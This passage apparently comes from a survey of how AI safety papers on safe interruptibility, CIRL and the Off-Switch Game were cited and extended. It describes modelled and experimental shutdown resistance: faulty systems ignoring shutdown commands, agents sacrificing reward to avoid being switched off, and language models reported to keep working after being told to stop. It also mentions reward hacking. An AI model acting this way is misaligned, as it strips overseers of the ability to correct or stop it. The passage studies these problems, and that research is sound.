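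Arnold and Scheutz, who work on human–robot interaction at Tufts University, object to the whole strategy in *The "big red button" is too late*. They describe the idea more accurately than most of the press did, as a way to intervene without the system learning to treat the intervention as a threat. But they argue that a last-minute stop comes too late, and they propose a different model for evaluating AI systems ethically. Their criticism applies to stop buttons in general and does not affect the 2016 proofs.

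Yudkowsky calls the paper "groundbreaking" in his wiki entry but summarises it loosely, describing a system that updates after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. That is closer to Armstrong's earlier idea of compensatory rewards, which the 2016 paper mentions as a previous attempt. Safe Sarsa leaves the reward unchanged and changes the next action used in the update. Even an admirer could cite the paper for the problem it raises without needing the details of its solution.

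### The off-switch test in 2026

Researchers now run the off-switch test on language models, and the test has been used more widely than the theorem behind it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the DeepMind worlds without telling them the goal or the rules. In the off-switch world, where the maximum safety score is about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged −46.

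Neither score is much evidence about interruptibility. Qwen treated the interruption cell as an object to collect and walked into it. Its reasoning after it was frozen was that the object "must have been picked up". Çağatan and Zhao call its good result accidental. GPT-4.1-mini's bad result, an average of −46, doesn't show that it resisted interruption. Attempts lasted at most 50 steps, and a model that never reached the goal would score −50, so GPT-4.1-mini must have rarely reached it.

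The experiment also departs from the original question of how interruptions affect learning. Çağatan and Zhao did not train the four models on the off-switch world, so the scores reflect how the models performed on an unfamiliar grid. They trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four other worlds. They use the name and the test, and credit the worlds to Leike and colleagues, but do not use the definition in their analysis.

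*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also uses the off-switch world, but its agents receive a description of the grid that omits what makes an action dangerous, and they have to discover this from experience. The experiments add everyday versions of the same dangers, in tasks such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance. The agent is supposed to learn that disabling the interruption is unsafe, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions not to affect what a system learns. Both of these 2026 papers treat interruptibility as one of several safety tests, and neither extends the theorem.

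### Why few papers built on it

People who already used Q-learning had no new method to adopt from the theorem, and those who used Sarsa needed to change only one term. The off-switch world did provide a score, but when Leike and colleagues introduced that test, an existing off-policy algorithm passed it in the same paper, so later researchers had no score to improve on.

The theorem left other problems open. Leike and colleagues list policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. These methods later became the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. A safely interruptible version might have been widely used, but only if interruptions were causing problems in practice. Researchers probably had little reason to look for one, because most reinforcement learning took place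 in games and simulators, where nobody had to step in to stop a physical robot.

Orseau and Armstrong also suggested studying scheduled interruptions, such as shutting a robot down for an hour every night at 2 a.m. A useful robot would plan for this by finishing or securing its work, without trying to prevent the shutdown. Their definition does not cover such a robot, because it requires a system to act as though it will never be interrupted again. They thought the problem might need a completely different solution, and none of the later papers described here attempts one.

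## Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning: a following in robotics and value alignment

While Orseau and Armstrong assumed the reward function was correct, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people actually want. They also wrote that a solution would be useful for self-driving cars, personal assistants and other robots that interact with people, so robotics researchers had a reason to read the paper even if long-term risk did not interest them.

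### One reward, known to one player

A CIRL game has two players, a person and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ (theta), that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, which never changes. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is. Together they try to maximise the expected total of

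γ^t × R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

over all steps t, where R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. A CIRL robot shares the person's reward, so it would bring the person coffee. More importantly, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were watching. In a CIRL game, the person gets more reward when the robot understands the goal, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any rule requiring them to.

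Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a precursor to CIRL, a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues in which a robot helps someone whose goal it cannot see. That model treats the person as part of the robot's environment, while CIRL makes the person a player who can plan around what the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this change crucial for modelling the person's incentive to teach the robot.

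In a CIRL game, the robot needs an estimate of what the person wants, the person needs an estimate of the robot's estimate, and so on without end, which could make the game impossible to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this by proving that any CIRL game can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation and keeps a running set of probabilities for the rest.

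The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players see, but not θ, which represents the person's goal. Suppose the person and the robot are cooking, and the person wants either soup or a sandwich. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator then learns about the goal from which ingredient the person adds. Because θ is the only hidden information in the game, the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

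The solution assumes the two players can agree on a joint plan before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and leave open how a real person and a robot would come to coordinate.

### Why a good demonstrator sometimes teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that expert behaviour can be poor teaching. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

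If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple instead, these are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that the person values both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples, and the total is 51.

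The mixed pair leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, two staples to 92 × (1 − θ), and two paperclips to 92 × θ. The person should therefore choose the mixed pair whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would have no reason to choose it unless θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated person steers the robot for the first half of the game while the robot infers the value of each area. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The expert demonstrator heads for the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that area is. The teaching demonstrator also visits other good areas. An algorithm chooses the teaching route with the highest total reward, after subtracting a penalty if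 the places visited differ from what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those preferences.

The comparison used 500 random sets of preferences, in a simpler version of the grid with 3 features and a harder one with 10. In both versions, teaching brought the robot's reward closer to what it would have earned had it known the preferences from the start. Teaching also did better on two further measures of how closely the robot's inferences matched the truth.

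A follow-up experiment varied how competent the robot expected its demonstrator to be. The robot learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. It also did badly when it expected perfection, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect route. It did best when it expected a competent but fallible demonstrator. All of the demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiments show that teaching would help, but not whether people actually teach.

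### What the NIPS reviewers thought

NIPS published four reviews of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The reviewers mostly liked the model but had doubts about the evidence for it. One praised a "general unifying framework" that includes inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching, but found the theoretical results straightforward and some of the proofs hand-wavy. A second considered the model novel and potentially practical, and wrote that its value would depend on how realistic it was. A third wanted an experiment with real data. The harshest reviewer called both the novelty and the technical quality doubtful, and wrote that the proof of the POMDP reduction was either wrong or unclear.

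The reviewer who wanted real data also asked whether the office-supplies result depends on the person and the robot having different abilities. It does in that example. If the robot, like the person, could make only two items, then at θ = 0.49 two staples from each would be worth 2.04, and a mixed pair from each only 2. But teaching can also help when abilities are equal, as in the grid experiment, where the robot moves in the same way whether or not the person steers it.

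None of the four reviewers mentioned AI safety, long-term risk or even value alignment. The closest any of them came was asking for an explanation of the story of King Midas, whose wish turned everything he touched to gold. They assessed the paper as a model of how robots learn from people, and the conference accepted it on that basis.

Hadfield-Menell seems to have expected this. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, he said that how people adapt their behaviour to what a future system will do is crucial to alignment. CIRL was meant to help study the limits of telling such a system what one wants. He said this motivated the paper, and that it was the kind of thing that could not "get through peer review in 2015".

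### Robots that expect to be taught

Roboticists and cognitive scientists at Berkeley took up the model first. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced CIRL's perfectly rational person with one drawn from psychology. Their simulated person usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the probability of choosing an action falls exponentially as the action gets worse. A constant, β, sets how reliably the person chooses good actions.

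In one example, a person wants soup while the robot believes the goal is salad. When the person does nothing at one point, the robot infers that anyone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails to work out the recipe from the same actions, because it assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew it.

With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the CIRL pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time and the ordinary pair 46%. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the success rates were 29% and 24%. Teaching therefore helps much only if the person's actions carry enough information to interpret.

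Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes, simulated people who taught the robot got the right dish more than 90% of the time on average, even if they made occasional mistakes. Those who acted as though they were alone got it about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational and about 40% if they were not. A pilot study with real people gave some encouraging signs that people do teach robots, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

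All of this work assumes that people know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Their setting resembles a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a robot helps someone who is still learning which machine is best. In the experiments, the robot's help improved results for most kinds of simulated learner, but a robot that treated the person's choices as settled preferences could do more harm than good. The paper appeared at a conference on human–robot interaction, well outside the usual venues for long-term safety work.

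These three papers build on CIRL in depth, and any count of citations that reuse a method should include them. But Hadfield-Menell and Dragan co-authored all three, and Russell co-authored the one by Malik and colleagues. The papers show the original group developing its own idea and provide little evidence of how many outsiders adopted it.

### Where reward learning sits on the map

Toner and Acharya (2022) take a wider view in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that maintains a map of scientific papers grouped by citation links. They searched the map with keywords for three kinds of safety research, then read titles and abstracts to discard groups that were mostly about other topics.

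One of the three kinds was reward learning, meaning methods that infer a goal from people. Its search terms included "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". Three clusters passed the screening, all in human–robot interaction.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Share relevant to reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robots learning from and working with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
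| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates because the report's main text and its appendix differ. Depending on which is right, between 63% and 72% of the 4,039 papers are relevant, and each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

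Work counts as "relevant" here if it involves a system that learns its goal from people, whatever the researchers' reasons for building it. Toner and Acharya write that much of this work appears to be done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and that reward learning may fit the label "AI safety" more awkwardly than their other two categories. The most-cited works in the clusters are a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel co-wrote one of those two papers and Russell the other, so two of the CIRL paper's four authors already had a large audience in this literature.

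In the CSET study, Toner and Acharya do not say which cluster contains the CIRL paper or any of the other three papers, and the CIRL paper may not be in a robotics cluster. They also found a cluster of 1,268 works on AI risk and the future of AI, which includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some technical safety research. Based on the map, many papers citing CIRL are probably about robots and have no safety motive, but only a count of the citing papers could confirm this.

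### Alignment theory and philosophy

Safety researchers had their own use for CIRL. The LessWrong post *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, by one of the researchers behind the bandit paper, describes a naive plan that people discussed before large language models. Researchers would collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to extract human values from it, and train an AI to maximise the result. The plan had widely recognised problems, and the post presents CIRL as an attempt to address some of them.

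The theory later expanded beyond the original model, and "assistance game" became the name for a broad class of problems. CIRL is the simplest case, as Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP. Rohin Shah and colleagues (not the Shah who studied the NIPS 2016 reviews) argued for the approach in a NeurIPS talk, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They compared it with the method of the preference paper and its successors, in which people judge a system's behaviour from outside. In an assistance game, the person acts in the same world as the system, which can ask a question or wait for more information before committing to an action.

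Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. An advanced system would have to track its uncertainty about human goals far better than any current inference method can.

Philosophers could cite the paper without using its mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He cites CIRL under revealed preferences, as a proposal for an AI to observe people, work out their goals, and cooperate with them to achieve those goals.

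Gabriel then argues that revealed preferences are a poor target. The same behaviour fits many different goals, and it gives no information about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. People also want things that harm themselves or, in some cases, others. Those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little, so a machine that served their preferences would help keep them deprived. He concludes that AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

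The description of CIRL leaves out its most distinctive feature, which is that the person can act in order to teach the robot. A person who waits, or who makes one paperclip and one staple, is communicating what they want, and the robot is supposed to interpret the action that way. This weakens the objection that behaviour is ambiguous, because a person who is trying to teach can choose actions that remove the ambiguity. It doesn't answer the moral objections, because a CIRL robot serves the person's goals (represented by θ) whatever they are, and the game contains only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version with several people whose goals conflict, but only as an interesting extension.

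Gabriel cites CIRL as one possible answer to what alignment should mean, and rejects that answer. The citations that treat CIRL as a definition come from the technical papers. Malik and colleagues cite it, together with *Superintelligence*, for the value alignment problem, and Fisac and colleagues introduce it as a formalisation of that problem. Neither paper discusses whether a robot should pursue what a person wants.

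### From three recipes to 10^400 possible houses

Solving CIRL for realistic tasks required a lot of computation. The coordinator in the POMDP reduction has to consider every possible rule for the person, where a rule specifies an action for each possible goal. If the person has A actions and there are G goals, there are A^G rules, and the coordinator must pair each one with each of the robot's actions.

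In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or do nothing. With three recipes, there are 3³ = 27 possible rules that assign the human an action for each recipe, or 81 combinations with the robot's three actions. Six recipes give 2,187 combinations at every step, and the time exact methods need grows exponentially with the number of combinations.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching over the rules. Because the person knows the goal, the algorithm can calculate directly what the person would do once it has a candidate plan for how the robot will respond to each action. It then has to search only over the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this method still finds the best solution. It also works for fallible people, provided that their choices depend on how good each option is.

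| Recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. When a third ingredient was added, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Even so, six recipes is a very small number, and Malik and colleagues wrote that they were still far from handling value alignment in the real world.

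Some researchers looked for ways to help people without working out their goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), including Abbeel and Dragan, trained assistants to increase a person's control over the surroundings, on the theory that this is useful for almost any goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) start from the assistance game but pursue a similar aim over longer stretches of time. One of their reasons for not inferring the reward is that a slightly wrong guess can make an assistant actively harmful.

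*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), again with Russell and Dragan as co-authors, kept the hidden goal but studied a much larger problem. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person tries to build a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each correct block change earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

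PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. In tests with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

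Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the AssistanceZero assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. A human expert scored 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert scored 1.7. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

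Part of this success came from simplifying the game. Laidlaw and colleagues first modelled how people play, using 18 recorded sessions with five participants, and then trained the assistant to work with that model. They rely on a result from Rohin Shah and colleagues that once the person's behaviour is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP, which can be solved without searching over decision rules for the person. This makes the person part of the environment again, as in the 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, rather than a player who plans around the robot's beliefs, as in CIRL.

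Nine years after the CIRL paper, Laidlaw and colleagues describe assistance games as a "poorly studied" way to train AI assistants. They blame the difficulty of planning under uncertainty and the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, which RLHF does without. Their Minecraft experiments don't include a full RLHF assistant for comparison, partly because people would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, that mean little on their own. They also sketch how a language model could train in an assistance game, with chat messages as the moves and a second model judging whether the user's task was done, but leave this for future work. The subject is still active, and Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists *AssistanceZero* alongside several other recent papers.

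## The Off-Switch Game: an argument cited by safety theorists and philosophers

In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the shutdown problem to a CIRL game small enough to solve by hand. Most researchers who built on the paper changed one of the game's assumptions and solved it again.

### What the robot gains by asking

A cleaning robot finds papers on an office floor and considers throwing them away. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, by announcing its plan and waiting for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

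Let U be the value of the action to the person. Going ahead yields U, and shutdown yields 0, whoever causes it. The robot tries to get the best result for the person but doesn't know U, while the person does. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the robot's gain over its best alternative is

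E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the values of U that the robot considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish, so clearing them is worth +10, and a 40% chance that someone still needs them, so clearing them is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action only when the papers are rubbish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, or 4 more than acting at once.

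Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this gain is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Even a robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish does slightly better by asking (9.9) than by acting (9.8). The researchers compare their result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker's expected results worse.

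The argument works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2, so the robot would do better to act. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working because the person's use of it is informative about U. This is the main difference from utility indifference, the proposal in *Corrigibility*, which at best leaves a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

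### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. The person then allows the clearing of real rubbish with probability 1 − e, and mistakenly allows the clearing of useful papers with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4.

| How often the person errs | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer |
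|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The 40% limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, because the possible gain and loss are the same size. A robot that is 90% sure would stop deferring once the person erred more than 10% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a person who never errs, and loses by deferring to one who sometimes does.

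Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled mistakes differently, making them more likely when less is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person errs 45% of the time when U is +1 or −1, but only 12% of the time when it is +10 or −10. Their example of someone too unreliable to defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch.

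A robot with too much confidence is hard to correct, so designers might try to secure obedience by making it very unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Researchers who changed the game

Six months after the off-switch manuscript appeared, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) called it "seminal" in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, but considered two of its assumptions unrealistic in most cases. The original calculations for a fallible person assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that the person's mistakes follow the formula above. Wängberg and colleagues allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability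 that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. In the example of the papers on the floor, the numbers are 0.6, 10, −10 and 1 − e twice, so 6 − 10e is a special case of their result.

This reanalysis came from Linköping University and the Australian National University, not Berkeley, but its authors already worked on AI safety. It grew out of a workshop in the MIRIx series, which MIRI sponsored. One author, Tom Everitt, later extended the interruptibility theorem with Langlois.

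In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) replaced the off-switch game's single decision with a series of orders. Three of the four researchers had also co-written the off-switch paper. They proved that a robot that infers a person's preferences from the orders can do better than one that obeys every order, unless the person never makes mistakes. This advantage depends on the robot having the right model of the person. A robot that overlooks something the person cares about obeys less often than it should, while one that considers irrelevant factors obeys too often. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots a model with too many factors rather than too few. They cite the off-switch paper in one sentence, together with *Corrigibility* and the interruptibility paper, as research on machines that at least obey shutdown commands.

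In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017), whose research MIRI supported, used a version of the same model to argue against relying on the off-switch result. In this version, the system's programmers may have made an error. An action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, and calculates 54 instead of −50. When the person tells a faulty system to shut down, it carries on, because every value it calculates for the action is positive. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2.

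If the programmers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, the average result can rise to 0.9. Even then, a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the command works if it finds a way to. Carey concludes that if the designers have made such errors, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The objection resembles the drugging example in *Corrigibility*, where uncertainty about the details of a goal does not help if the goal itself is wrong. Carey's paper responds directly to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had named errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work.

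Later writers could learn of the problem from Carey's paper alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, takes its definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues. It cites Carey for the finding that a system may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Such citations count toward Carey's paper, even though the argument began with the off-switch paper.

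*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the value of running the code in each is as follows:

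| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with the old version should refuse, because running unknown code there is worth −1 on average, and a person with the new version should agree. The average result is then 1. They do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which can crash an old computer. So the assistant avoids the off switch in some cases even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

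Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the person more information, or letting the person and the assistant exchange short messages, can sometimes make the assistant defer less. The group worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had helped fund the original research, and Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers. Garber and colleagues mention another variation, from a 2022 paper by Freedman and Gleave, in which asking the person carries a penalty.

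### Philosophers and the limits of the proof

Much of the argument's wider audience probably learned of it from *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, which presents the result as a step towards provably beneficial AI. In the book, a robot called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025) borrows this example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the most direct philosophical criticism of the off-switch paper, and gives two reasons to doubt that a real AI would meet the conditions of the proof.

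Neth argues that an AI may not value learning. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain to revise their probabilities correctly when they learn something. But designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such an AI sometimes does better to avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Correct revision is also too hard to compute in general, so an advanced AI should expect to make mistakes occasionally. In some situations, even a tiny chance of error makes it rational to refuse free information.

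The other reason is that Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. She may lie, deceive herself or be misheard. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answers are always right. If they are wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

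This example does not refute the original theorem, which assumes a rational person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that mistakes can remove the reason to defer. Neth also assumes that the person is equally likely to make a mistake however much is at stake. If most mistakes concerned trivial decisions, as in the original model, Rob could tolerate more of them. The criticism is stronger against the purpose of the game, which appeared to spare designers from writing a perfect reward function because an uncertain robot would ask. If answers can mislead, whether the robot asks depends on its initial probabilities, which may be just as hard for designers to get right.

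Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring, which "The Off-Switch Game" treats as nearly the same thing. A robot that hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself can never expect to do worse by listening. But if her answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. He therefore has a reason to listen to her but not to obey her, and an off switch works only if he obeys.

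The citation in Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is closer to the usual kind. The paper proves three theorems about why it is hard to design a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. According to one, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether someone presses the button later. An agent that aims to discover facts might give up 50 today to avoid a shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

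A footnote in Thornley's paper lists twelve earlier papers on the shutdown problem, including the off-switch, CIRL and interruptibility papers. He sets aside the approach of making agents always do what people want, because it may prove too difficult, and looks for other ways to keep them shutdownable. The robot in the off-switch game defers only because it is trying to do what the person wants. The off-switch paper therefore belongs to the approach he sets aside, which gives him a reason not to argue with it at length.

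Neth's and Thornley's papers both appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and both have links to the earlier researchers. Neth presented his at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Thornley thanks Carey for comments.

### Experiments on language models

Recent experiments have found that some language models, in some settings, keep working or try to prevent a shutdown after being told to stop. The way three papers from 2025 and 2026 use the off-switch paper gives little sign that these findings have renewed interest in it.

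In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the experiments and cites the off-switch paper in his introduction as one of three sources for the shutdown problem. He later lists it, with the CIRL and interruptibility papers, among formal results that people use to argue that the problem need not be hard. He then examines Thornley's theorems, which suggest that it is hard. Thorstad doubts that the experiments or the theorems yet show that people would be unable to stop a machine from causing a catastrophe. He also objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance, as the off-switch paper had reported of its own solution.

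Experimental work seems to rely on the paper less. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) introduces its tests of language models by listing eight theoretical works, dated 2008 to 2024, which suggest that agents may resist shutdown. The list includes *Corrigibility*, Russell's book and Thornley's paper, but not the off-switch paper. Thornley is one of the team and had cited the off-switch paper before, so the team knew about it. The paper would have fitted the list, because it proves that a robot which takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its switch unless the person is perfectly rational. But readers remember it for the opposite conclusion, and Russell's book covers the same material.

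The third paper, Neth's, discusses the off-switch game at length but doesn't use the experiments in its argument. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. An experimenter can measure whether a model stops when told to without knowing what value, if any, it assigns to stopping, and so doesn't need the formula. Three papers are too few to rule out a rise in citations of the off-switch paper after the experiments began, and checking for one would require yearly counts.

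### Four influential citations

Only four of the off-switch paper's 183 citations are labelled "influential". This may be because researchers cite it for its conclusion, or just as an example of work on shutdown, without using the game themselves. The sentence in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Thornley's footnote and Thorstad's lists all fit this explanation.

Among the papers that alter or dispute the game, those by Wängberg and colleagues, Carey, Garber and colleagues, and Neth all depend on the original model or its theorem, and the one by Freedman and Gleave appears to as well. If the index contains all five, the software has missed at least one paper that builds on the game, and it may have missed many more. Still, about 22 of the 183 citations would have to come from such papers for the share to match the preference paper's 12%. Papers with "off-switch" in the title are the easiest to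 find and the most likely to use the model, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

The papers that use the game treat it as a theoretical model rather than a training method. They change an assumption, work out the new condition under which the robot defers, and publish a theorem or a counterexample. This is of little use to someone who builds household robots, because the game assumes that the robot already has a set of probabilities for U and does not explain how to obtain them. All of these papers are about safety or the philosophy of AI, and unlike the CIRL paper, none has also found an audience in robotics.

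The off-switch paper shares more readers with the interruptibility paper. Wängberg and colleagues, Milli and colleagues, Thornley, and Thorstad all cite both, usually in the same list. Many of the interruptibility paper's uncounted citations may therefore come from the same people and be just as brief.

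## Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences before ChatGPT, 2017–2021

The robot in the off-switch game already has a set of probabilities for what the person wants. In the preference paper, Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to train a neural network on information about what people want without requiring too much human effort. They published a working algorithm with its settings, and most of the early research that built on the paper reused or modified the algorithm.

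### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

A reinforcement learning system needs a reward at every step and may take tens of millions of steps to learn a task. Christiano and colleagues trained their systems on Atari video games for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play. A person could not score all of that, so the reward model supplies the rewards.

Three processes run at the same time:

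1. The system acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far, leaving out the pairs that the person could not compare.

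As the reward model improves, the system behaves differently, and the new behaviour supplies new clips to judge.

The reward model gives a number to each step, but the person compares whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards for all the steps in clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The probability that the person prefers A is then

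P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

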